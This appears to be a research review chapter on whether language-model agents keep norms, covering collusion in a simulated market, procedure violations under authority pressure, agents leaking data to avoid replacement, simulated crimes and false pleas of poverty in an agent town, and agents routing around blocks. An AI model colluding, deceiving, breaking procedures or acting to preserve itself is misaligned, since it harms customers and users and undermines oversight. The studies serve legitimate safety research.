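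Such a norm can outlast everyone who wanted it. Suppose the customers in a shop shout at anyone who lets a frail person go first. A kind customer gains 2 points from letting the person go first and loses 5 if shouted at. If the nearest bystander shouts with probability s, the expected gain is 2 − 5s, so even a kind customer stops once s exceeds 40%. A newcomer with Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier would learn to stop too, and would earn a bonus for joining in the shouting, which raises s for the next newcomer.

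The Bayesian agents partly solve this problem, because they keep the probability that a norm exists separate from the penalty they assign to breaking it. A designer can set that penalty to zero for a rule that harms people. The agent would still predict that the shop disapproves of letting frail people in, but it could let them in anyway, though people would still shout at it. The classifier doesn't allow this, because the bonus applies to every sanction it predicts. But setting the penalty to zero requires the designer to recognise the harmful rules, and so to write down at least some norms by hand.

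## Do language-model agents keep rules given to them in words?

Language-model agents can usually interpret norms written in ordinary sentences. GPT-5.6 Sol passed most of the NormGym tests once the prompt stated the norm. But complying in those tests required little more than a detour or a pause, whereas at the counter, an agent that obeys "wait your turn" loses 2.8 points.

People can put a written rule in an agent's prompt or train the model to follow it. The agent reads a prompt rule along with its task, and the rule stops having an effect once somebody deletes it. Training changes the model itself, so it tends to follow the rule even when no prompt mentions it. A shop can write a prompt rule in a minute and change it the next day, but only someone who can train the model can build a rule in. Training therefore suits general principles such as honesty better than details such as the shape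 of one shop's queue.

### Training a model on a written specification

AI developers describe the behaviour they want in long documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Like other written norms, these documents contain contradictions and ambiguities. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found thousands of them by generating over 300,000 user requests that set the documents' principles against each other.

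Developers usually train a specification into a model by fine-tuning the model on example conversations in which it behaves as intended. However, the same examples can fit several different rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) therefore first train the model on a large, varied set of artificial documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it, then fine-tune the model on the example conversations.

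Two copies of a small model illustrate the effect. Both were fine-tuned on the same conversations about cheese, in which the model preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Earlier documents had explained these preferences to one copy as a liking for affordable things and to the other as a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy also preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

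A more serious test put a model in charge of a company's email, where it discovered that it might be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations that did not resemble this situation. With both training steps, harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on examples that included written-out reasoning, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. With far more of these examples, fine-tuning alone nearly matched the two-step result on Qwen3-32B, so the extra step may mainly reduce the number of examples needed.

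The researchers also compared ways of writing the specification. When it contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. Splitting the rules into more detailed ones reduced this to 12%, and adding an equal amount of text about the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2%.

These tests involved one agent at a time, and the specification dealt with self-preservation rather than a norm that a group upholds. They are good evidence that principles learned in training can carry over to new situations, but they don't show what happens when other agents benefit from breaking the rule.

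### A market with a written ban

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a prompt rule under that kind of pressure. Two agents each ran a firm, and both firms could make two products, A and B. In every round, each agent chose how much of each to make, up to 100 units in total. The more of a product the two firms made, the lower its price. Economists call this a Cournot market. The agents couldn't send each other messages, but they saw the quantities, prices and profits of up to 30 past rounds and could keep notes.

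The experiment is modelled on an earlier one, whose numbers show why the firms might collude. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity of that product the two firms make. Firm 1 can make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and firm 2's costs are the reverse. If each firm chooses its best response to the other, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both prices are then about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 per round.

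The firms can do better by dividing the market. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise to 70, customers get less, and each firm earns 1,800. But a firm that also makes 20 units of its rival's product earns 2,000, while the rival's profit falls to 1,200, so each firm is tempted to break the arrangement. It lasts only if both agents hold back round after round, which they can learn to do without making an agreement.

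The researchers measured how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive outcome. They combined the two measures into a collusion score from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). With the numbers above, a run counts as severe if, for example, a firm makes more than about 5.3 times as much of one product as of the other, compared with 1.75 times under competition.

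They compared three regimes:

- With no rule, the prompt only told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit.
- With a written prohibition, the prompt also banned coordinating quantities, dividing the market and holding back output to raise prices. It warned that somebody might be monitoring the agents' decisions.
- With sanctions, a public table listed the possible statuses of a firm, what moves a firm from one to another, and what each costs. A separate program, which didn't use a language model, checked the market every round and applied the table. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit (at least $200), and as a last resort shut it out for several rounds. Firms that stopped colluding could regain good standing.

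Each regime had 90 runs.

| Regime | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Written prohibition | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.02 |
| Sanctions | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.82 |

The small difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The runs used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the other two. The prohibition lowered Grok-4 Fast's average score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. Sanctions lowered the score in all six pairings.

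### Why the sanctions worked better

The sanctions changed which choice was most profitable. In the example above, a firm earns 1,800 per round by dividing the market and 1,444 by competing, a difference of 356, or about 20% of the 1,800. A fine of 35% would reduce the 1,800 to 1,170, making competing more profitable. The prohibition changed none of these profits, and the agent's prompt still included the instruction to maximise them.

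But the sanctions regime also gave the agents better information. The prohibition didn't define how much specialisation was too much, even though a firm that competes fairly also makes more of its cheaper product. Under sanctions, each agent received a notice every round with its status, advice to diversify, and the number of clean rounds it still needed. The experiment didn't test these notices without fines, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the fines.

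A bigger problem is that success was measured by a collusion score made up of specialisation and market dominance, which the program also sanctioned. A lower score therefore shows that agents learned to avoid what the program detected, but they may still have been overcharging customers. Suppose both firms make 30 units of each product. Prices are 70, as in the divided market, and each firm earns 1,500, which is more than it would earn by competing. But the collusion score is zero, because neither firm specialises or dominates. The program might have caught this scheme, because it also looked for firms whose quantities stayed too similar.

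Profits were 16% lower with sanctions than with no rule, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the program issued 427 fines over the 90 runs. Those fines would have reduced profits even if customers had paid the same prices. Prices or total output would be a better test.

The researchers chose the fines and other settings in pilot runs, discarding versions that failed to reduce severe market division. They then fixed the design and collected new runs, so the result isn't just a product of selecting lucky pilot runs. However, they used only one fixed wording of the prohibition. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that this prohibition didn't work on these small models, but weaker evidence that written rules in general can't work.

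### When a written rule was enough

A better-worded rule did work in Abdullah X's experiment with the restricted file. Without any rule, the planning agent broke the restriction on sending the file outside in 46 of 384 runs. A short rule reduced this to 27 runs. With a detailed rule, the agent never tried to break the restriction, though zero in 384 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

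The detailed rule closed the obvious loophole by stating that summarising or relabelling a file doesn't lift its restriction. It also told the agent it could use an inside specialist or request approval instead. More detail didn't always help, since a version that also showed the agent the file's original permission led to seven violations.

The agent also lost little by complying. It earned 10 points for taking the outside route without approval and as little as 2 for the inside route, but it could get approval for the outside route and still earn 9. Complying therefore took away only a tenth of its reward, compared with a fifth in the market example. Only the planning agent made decisions, so no rival could profit from its good behaviour. A rule in words is more likely to hold when it points to a permitted option nearly as good as the forbidden one. At the counter, that option might be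 taking a number and sitting down to wait.

Stating a limit can also lead agents to request more than they need. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, four agents each requested a share of 100 units of computing power, and no request could exceed 30. When the agents were meant to maximise the whole group's benefit but didn't know the limit, those that needed less than 30 requested exactly 30 in 2 of 256 cases. When the prompt stated the limit, they did so in 16. Adding a sentence that asked them to request only what they needed reduced this to zero. There was no sanction for ignoring that request, but the group lost nothing when agents followed it.

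### Finishing the task by breaking procedure

Agents at work often face rules about how to do a task, such as checking a customer's consent before opening a file. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, built the benchmark MAC-Bench to test whether agents follow such procedures under pressure. They turned laws, security standards and company policies into 847 rules that software can check, then used the rules to generate 4,128 scenarios, each with simulated databases, files and services.

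Every agent's prompt contained the same "Compliance Charter" on data protection and security. The task then pressured the agent to ignore the charter, for example with a tight deadline or a claim that the chief executive had authorised the agent to skip a login check. The benchmark records every step, so it can also detect omissions that don't show in the result, such as a missing consent check.

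Each run gets a violation score, the share of the applicable rules that the agent broke, weighted by seriousness. If three rules apply, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the agent breaks only the first, the score is 5/10, or 50%. The compliance rate is 100% minus the average violation score. A rate of 35% means that the average violation score was 65%, not that 35% of runs were free of violations.

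In the main test, agents worked in a hierarchical team under combined pressure from authority and urgency. Teams running on GPT-5 finished 98.2% of their tasks, with a compliance rate of 35.2%. Claude 3 had the highest compliance rate of the 12 models, 52.1%, and finished 91.4% of tasks. DeepSeek-V3 finished 93.9%, with a compliance rate of 19.8%. These models are now old, so what made compliance fall matters more than the exact figures.

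In tests that applied one kind of pressure at a time to six models, appeals to authority lowered compliance the most, by an average of 48.8 percentage points from a baseline of about 97%. Vague instructions lowered it by 38.4 points, urgency by 34.7 and emotional appeals by 28.8. The charter and the executive's supposed order both reach the agent as text, so the agent has to decide which to follow, and a fine would at least give it a reason to follow the charter beyond the wording.

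The benchmark's summary measures are less convincing. One multiplies the share of finished tasks by the compliance rate, which for GPT-5 gives 34.6%. Suppose an agent finishes half its tasks and has a compliance rate of 50%. The product is 25% whether it followed every rule in the runs it finished or broke every rule in them. Another measure, the "Machiavellian Gap", compares how much pressure reduces compliance with how much it reduces success:

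gap = |(C₀ − C₁) − (S₀ − S₁)|

Here C is the compliance rate and S the success rate, without pressure (0) and with it (1). A large gap is meant to identify an agent that breaks rules to reach its goal. But because the measure takes an absolute value, an agent that keeps every rule while its success rate falls by 60 points gets the same gap as one that completes every task while its compliance rate falls by 60 points. The measure also can't distinguish an agent that deliberately breaks a rule from one that forgets it.

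Zhao and colleagues also ran the same model, GPT-4o, in four set-ups.

| Set-up | Tasks finished | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| Hierarchical team | 96.8% | 38.5% |
| Team with fixed roles and procedures | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| Team whose members debate decisions | 89.1% | 70.3% |

The hierarchical team finished the most tasks but broke far more rules than the single agent. The researchers suspect that each member focused on its own subtask and none kept track of the whole policy. The other two teams complied almost as well as the single agent, so having several agents isn't enough to explain the violations.

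### Nobody's job

Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, where people are less likely to step in when others could. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it directly in teams of Claude models. All members of a team had the same goal, so they had no competing interests.

In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in this exercise if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. No software could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between saving patients and staying within budget.

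One study compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, each of which wrote one part of the software. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points. A developer therefore can't use a model's general ability, or its results on another task, to predict how safely a team will act.

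Another model read the agents' transcripts of the sepsis task and recorded whether any agent tested the finished software on real data, whether any noticed that it was missing patients, and whether any then tried to fix it. Agents in teams did each of these less often than single agents. When they did notice the harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to a colleague.

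Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was only 4 points, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. But the researchers didn't control the behaviours directly, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In the news task they accounted for only 16%, which could be due to chance.

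Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close it either, nor did telling them all to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped with some models but not others.

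The team's safety score rose most when one programmer acted as safety lead, with the authority to change anyone's code, and the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole team. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the score, averaged over all five models. In the news task, the score is the share of recommended articles that aren't misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
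|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Both | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The lead seems to have worked by making it more likely that somebody tested and fixed the software. The specification hardly changed that likelihood, and probably worked by making each programmer more cautious about its own part. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead also raised the ethics scores of teams of Opus 4.1 agents above the single agent's.

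The same duty worked when assigned to one agent and failed when assigned to all, which is useful for designers who write norms. But the study treats the single agent's balance between safety and cost as correct, even though the instructions didn't rank the two goals. A team that treats more patients also exceeds the budget by more.

### Agents that serve different people

A manager can name a safety lead when all the agents belong to one team, but agents that each serve a different customer in a queue have no manager to do this. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users share a limited resource. It compared one agent serving all the users with a group in which each user had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages.

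In the first of four settings, researchers shared a budget for running AI models overnight. In the second, programmers queued to get their changes into a shared project before a deadline. In the third, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to move a routine patient to another time. In the fourth, personal assistants arranged a group meal order or booking in which one user had a special request. The table shows results for two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

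| Setting and measure | One agent for all (Opus / Sonnet) | Separate agents (Opus / Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget: share of the best possible value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Project queue: share of the best possible value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and routine patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
| Group order: special request honoured | 88% / 75% | 44% / 37% |

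Agents were more passive in larger groups. In the budget setting, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents acted in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead interfered too much, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so scoring agents only on total value would reward them for breaking a norm that most users would want them to keep.

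Written instructions worked very well in some settings. At the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a waiting list or a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. The researchers told every agent not to do this, to act on relevant information even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, higher than when a single agent handled all patients. In the project queue, the agents also did much better once they knew the release manager's order of priority.

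House rules for group orders were less successful. One rule barred agents from changing another user's items before getting a message from that user's agent. With the rules in the prompt, Opus 5's agents honoured the special request 58% of the time, up from 44%, and Sonnet 5's did so 61% of the time, up from 37%. But more than 90% of the harmful changes to other users' items still came before any message from the owner's agent. Agents made at least one harmful change to the special request in 73% of Opus 5's runs, the same as without the rules, and in 58% of Sonnet 5's, down from 74%.

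The instructions probably worked better at the clinic because they told each agent how to serve its own patient. Under the house rules, an agent had to hold back for the sake of another agent's user, which is closer to what a social norm requires. The house rules also depended on the agent having read its messages. Without them, another agent had sent the special request to the one placing the order in at least 94% of completed orders, but the request had reached that agent's working text in only 47% to 67%, depending on the model. In the rest, the agent placed the order before seeing the message.

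The researchers reran failed group orders with a small change to the ordering system, which blocked checkout until the agent placing the order had read its messages. The agents then honoured the request in 73% of reruns with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% without the block. Giving only one lead agent the right to check out made almost no difference, because the lead could still place the order before reading its messages.

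## Do sanctions deter language-model agents, or must violations be blocked?

The group-order agents did better once the software blocked checkout until they had read their messages. The designers could instead have left checkout open and fined agents that ordered too early, but a fine affects a language-model agent differently from a reinforcement learner. A fine for jumping the queue lowers a learner's estimate of the value of jumping, so the learner waits even if nothing reminds it of the fine. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works as an agent, so the fine reaches it only as text, such as "you lost 290 points for jumping the queue", and has no effect once that text is gone from both the prompt and the agent's notes.

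Whether a fine deters a language-model agent also depends on its goal. An agent prompted to collect points has a reason to avoid another fine, but losing points may not matter to one prompted to liven up the shop by picking fights. However, a language-model agent can respond to a written threat before anyone has fined it, while an agent that learns from penalties has to experience one first.

### Threats without punishment

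*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested threats of punishment on 10,000 simulated people. Each had a profile with details such as age, income and education, and made a single decision, for example whether to shoplift from a luxury store. The prompt offered two legal options and one illegal one, and described the likely punishment at one of six levels. Crime rose sharply when the simulated people were told that people rarely get into trouble for it. When they were told that serious consequences were likely, none chose the crime.

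No agent in this experiment was punished, so it measures only how agents react to the threat of punishment. There were also few offenders to deter. When the prompt didn't mention punishment, only about 1.2% of the agents in the main test stole and 0.3% attacked someone.

In a longer simulation by the same researchers, a company tried to maximise its profit at the expense of three workers, while a language model wrote new laws in response to the workers' lawsuits. When fines made one kind of exploitation too expensive, the company switched to another that the laws didn't yet cover. The workers still ended up better off than without laws, with a welfare score of 67.5 compared with 58.8.

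### A town with rules but no enforcement

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town where ten language-model agents lived for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, which let them vote, send messages and write diaries, but also punch, steal and set fire to buildings. The town's constitution, the agents' prompts and the tool descriptions all prohibited theft, violence and arson. Agents could report a crime at the police station, but nothing happened to the offender. The researchers ran the same town with different models.

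| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all died within four days) | Rose rapidly |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few |
| All four models mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |

The number of survivors is a poor measure of crime, because agents die when they run out of energy. But the last column shows that the same written rules were enough to restrain one model and had little effect on two others.

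The Claude town's crime record understates its dishonesty. The town had 18 confirmed cases, more than any other town, of agents begging for credits, the town's currency, while falsely claiming to have none. The rules also prohibited deception, but the crime count didn't include it because lying requires no special tool.

In the mixed town, 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions were violations, compared with 4.6% in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the better-behaved majority restrained them. If so, the agents around it can affect an agent's behaviour more than a fine does. However, Grok ran only three of the ten characters in the mixed town, so the difference may partly reflect which characters those were. The figures also come from one representative run per town.

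### Sanctions and blocking in the same town

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt a smaller version of the town from the published prompts and logs, and added enforcement. They ran all ten agents on Grok 4.20 because the original Grok town had been so violent. Their four studies had 79 runs in total, each lasting two or three simulated days, and they wrote down their hypotheses before each study's main runs.

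Study 2 gave agents a reason to commit crimes. Punching or intimidating somebody earned 80 points of Influence, which raised an agent's pay at work. The study compared four regimes:

- With no enforcement, crimes had no legal consequences.
- With witness reports, a victim or witness could report a crime. Reports succeeded about as often as such crimes lead to legal action in New South Wales, for example 49% of the time for intimidation. The offender then received a sanction immediately.
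- With a signed record, the system logged every action, so every true report succeeded.
- With blocking, the software refused every attempt to punch, intimidate, steal or burn.

The table gives totals over five runs.

| Regime | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Successful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 0 of 3 |
| Sanctions, witness reports | 267 | 18 | 17 of 43 |
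| Sanctions, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 of 11 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 | No reports |

Anchor, a character instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", committed most of the crimes. The totals were higher with sanctions than without, but this doesn't show that sanctions backfired, because runs with the signed record and identical rules had anywhere from 2 to 123 crimes. Blocking guaranteed zero crimes because the tools didn't work when an agent tried to commit one. The software blocked 37 attempts, 36 of them by Anchor.

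Reports were rare in Study 2 because agents had to walk to the police station to file them. Study 3 let them report from anywhere, and the share of crimes reported rose to about a third. With witnesses, 42% of the reports succeeded and there were 154 crimes over five runs. With the signed record, 92% succeeded and there were 118 crimes.

Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in Study 3. The sanctioned agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when little time was left to reoffend. The median delay before the next crime was one game hour, the length of one turn, so a sanctioned agent typically reoffended on its next turn.

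The other nine agents committed 28 crimes with witness reports and 11 with the signed record. They received only three sanctions between them, so their own experience of punishment can't explain the difference. It may be due to chance or to the prompts, which said that a reported crime "may be proven" with witness reports and is always proven with the signed record. An effect of the prompts would fit the shoplifting experiment, where a threat was enough to deter the agents.

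The evidence is limited because the researchers used one model, ran each condition three to five times, and did no significance tests. They also had an interest in the outcome, since all three helped design the blocking system. They published their code and data and reported every run, including incomplete ones.

### Why the sanctions failed

One explanation is that offenders could still expect to gain Influence from intimidation. An offender lost 210 points after a successful report, but only about a third of crimes led to a report. By Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rough calculation, the expected loss was therefore 0.33 × 210 = 69 points with the signed record and about 34 with witnesses, compared with a gain of 80. To outweigh that gain, the sanction would have had to exceed about 240 points with the signed record and 500 with witnesses. Continuing was the best choice for an agent that maximised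 only Influence, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a large enough sanction would have deterred it.

Influence probably had little effect on Anchor's behaviour, though. The researchers repeated some runs with the effects of Influence switched off, and crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report against it as more conflict, not as a setback. For an agent whose goal is to create conflict, a sanction may be a sign of success. A larger fine would then achieve little, while a suspension would work whatever the agent's goal, because it blocks the agent for a time.

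The profile doesn't fully explain the behaviour either. In the mixed town of *Emergence World*, Anchor ran on Gemini 3 Flash and committed only 3 of the 237 recorded violations. The towns differed in other ways, but the same profile evidently doesn't lead to violence with every model.

### Enforcement that relies on volunteers

Some sanctions depend on somebody reporting the violation, and reporting can be risky. In Study 2, offenders committed 28 crimes against agents who had reported them in the runs with witness reports, and 33 in the runs with the signed record. In Study 3 the figures were 15 and 17. Hyland-Wood and colleagues call this retribution, which is plausible, but an agent that attacks others as often as Anchor did would attack some reporters even if it weren't seeking retribution.

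Punishing others can also be expensive. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a shared pot, which grew by 60% before the group divided it equally. A contributor gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, tokens for each token contributed, so contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor with fewer tokens.

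Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewards and punishments. Spending one token either gave another member one token or took three away. The table shows four of the models and people who had played a similar game.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Choice of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
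|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last two are early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. o1-mini's outputs often included the explanation that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. Llama agents contributed almost everything although they hardly ever punished one another, so they would probably have cooperated without punishment.

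The o3-mini agents all joined the group with sanctions and punished more often, but their contributions stayed at around half of their tokens. With contributions of 11.1 and no punishment, each would have earned 20 − 11.1 + 1.6 × 11.1 + 20 = 46.7 tokens a round. They earned about 41 to 43, so punishment reduced their earnings by several tokens a round without making them more cooperative.

The prompt in this game deliberately stated no goal, so the difference between older and reasoning models may reflect their default goals more than their response to sanctions. This difference also seems to be out of date. In later tests, newer models instructed to maximise their own points rarely cooperated in one-off games, whether or not they used reasoning.

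### Agreements that remove the temptation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran those later tests with six models in four games. One game was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperating players get 2 points each, two defecting players get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. The table shows the average payoff across all four games, on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

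| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation (players see a new partner's past behaviour) | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

A mediator plays for anyone who delegates the decision to it, following a plan that everyone knows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player whose partner delegates then gets 2 points by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 point either way. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, even though no player punishes another.

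A contract can change the payoffs so that cooperating is best whatever the other player does. Suppose both players agree that a defector pays the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. Cooperating against a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, while defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that score best. Without a mechanism, the average payoff fell from 7% to 2%. With repeated play, a mediator or contracts, it rose to at least 99%. Agents that pursue their own points more successfully therefore cooperate more if the rules reward cooperation, and less if they don't.

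Such a contract is a sanction both sides have agreed to, so language-model agents can respond to sanctions. They also responded to them in the Cournot market, where severe collusion became rare under sanctions. In both cases, software imposed the sanction without waiting for a report, the sanction could outweigh the gain from the violation, and it took away what the agents were prompted to maximise. In the simulated town, sanctions depended on reports, offenders still gained from crime on average, and the main offender wanted conflict.

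### Eight ways to run a market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several of these mechanisms in one market. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods but needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit it received of a good it needed. Agents bartered, and either side could take the other's goods without handing over its own. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own total points.

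Scripted cheaters joined after 50, 100 and 150 rounds, until they made up 16 of the 34 agents. The table shows the average points per honest agent.

| Mechanism | First 50 rounds, no scripted cheaters | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator with fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
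| Contracts with a penalty | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints | 206 | 852 |
| Sanctions that agents pay for themselves | 189 | 685 |

If both traders used the mediator, it exchanged the goods and neither could cheat. It charged no fee and required only one extra action. Agents used it for 58% of trades.

Sanctions, which let an agent spend 1 point to take 3 from any other agent, gave the worst result. Ng and Shen attribute this to free-riding, because each agent would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. That can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished anyone, the agents should have earned about as much as they did with messages only. They earned 41% less in the first 50 rounds, before any scripted cheaters arrived. Unless this was an unlucky run, the agents must have lost points by punishing one another or traded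 less because they feared punishment. Each mechanism was run only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

The regulator, which the researchers adapted from the Cournot market, did slightly better than messages alone. Its advantage may have been small partly because cheating triggered it only if an agent cheated in more than 40% of its recent trades or repeatedly cheated the same partner. An agent that cheated different partners in a third of its trades could go unpunished. Scripted cheaters don't respond to fines, so only suspensions could stop them.

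Contracts were less successful here than in *CoopEval*, probably because agents had to propose, review and sign each one. That process can work for a single decision but be too slow for thousands of small ones. The agents completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with messages only.

### What gets past a block

Agents often look for another way to do what a block prevents. In some runs of Study 1 of the simulated town, the software capped each type of crime at a quota based on Australian crime rates. No run exceeded its quota, but in one run the agents used up the quota for intimidation and switched to punching. The company in *Law in Silico* adapted to new laws similarly. In Abdullah X's experiment with the restricted file, the guard that checked the file's current label blocked at least one attempt in 32 runs, and in eight of those the agent later broke the rule.

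Blocking certain tools also doesn't prevent harm that agents can do with ordinary speech. The blocking system refused only four tools, so it would have let through the false pleas of poverty in the Claude town. Ng and Shen exploited a similar gap in their own mediator by replacing the scripted cheaters with language-model agents that sowed distrust, for example by claiming that a trader's partner was saving its best offers for somebody else. The mediator could guarantee a trade, but it couldn't make suspicious agents willing to trade. The most effective version of the attack also flooded honest agents with bait offers, and lowered their earnings by 13%.

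### When the enforcer cheats

Blocking also requires someone to run the software. In the first three studies of the simulated town, a single honest system ran it. Study 4 divided the agents among three organisations and let the organisation that included Anchor host the system. When the host was honest, there were no crimes in five runs.

The researchers then programmed the host to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against agents from the other two organisations. Over five runs, Anchor committed 71 crimes, 39 of them against members of its own organisation. The host rejected all 42 complaints about its agents and upheld all 55 of its own false reports, so innocent agents received 55 sanctions.

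The victims, agents in the two honest organisations, filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected them to stop reporting once their complaints achieved nothing. Nobody proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, even though the rules allowed it. By contrast, the workers in *Law in Silico* filed about half as many lawsuits when the courts were corrupt.

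The alternative was a shared record with no host, in which each organisation checked every action itself. An action took effect only if every organisation except the actor's accepted it. A report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused's found the crime in its records. With the same cheating, there were no crimes and all 55 false reports failed.

This result follows from the rules, because the cheating organisation had no say over its own agents' actions and the other two were honest. The same rules would also let a dishonest organisation reject legal actions by other organisations' agents, or protect another organisation's offender by denying that the crime was in its own records. The scripted cheating included neither tactic, and the agents could not attack the record itself.

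## What happens when agents turn the enforcement system against each other?

The false reports in the simulated town came from a host that the researchers had programmed to cheat. Language-model agents also file false reports without being programmed to, because they benefit from removing a competitor whether or not it broke a rule. A designer could avoid the problem by not relying on reports, but that takes a lot of resources in a large open system.

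### Why large systems rely on reports

A central monitor has to check what every agent does, so its work grows at least in proportion to the number of agents. It grows faster if a norm requires comparing pairs of agents, for example to see which arrived first. Sixteen agents form 120 pairs, and 1,000 form almost half a million. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposes that the agents check one another.

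Their example is a website with a norm against bad posts, such as defamatory ones. Checking a post takes effort, so agents need a reason to do it. Fines can't pay for the work, because an agent that owes a fine can leave and rejoin under a new identity. Instead, each post costs one token, and an agent that finds a bad post earns several. If one post in five is bad, the finder gets five tokens, so a check earns one token on average. To keep posting, an agent has to check about one post for each post it makes.

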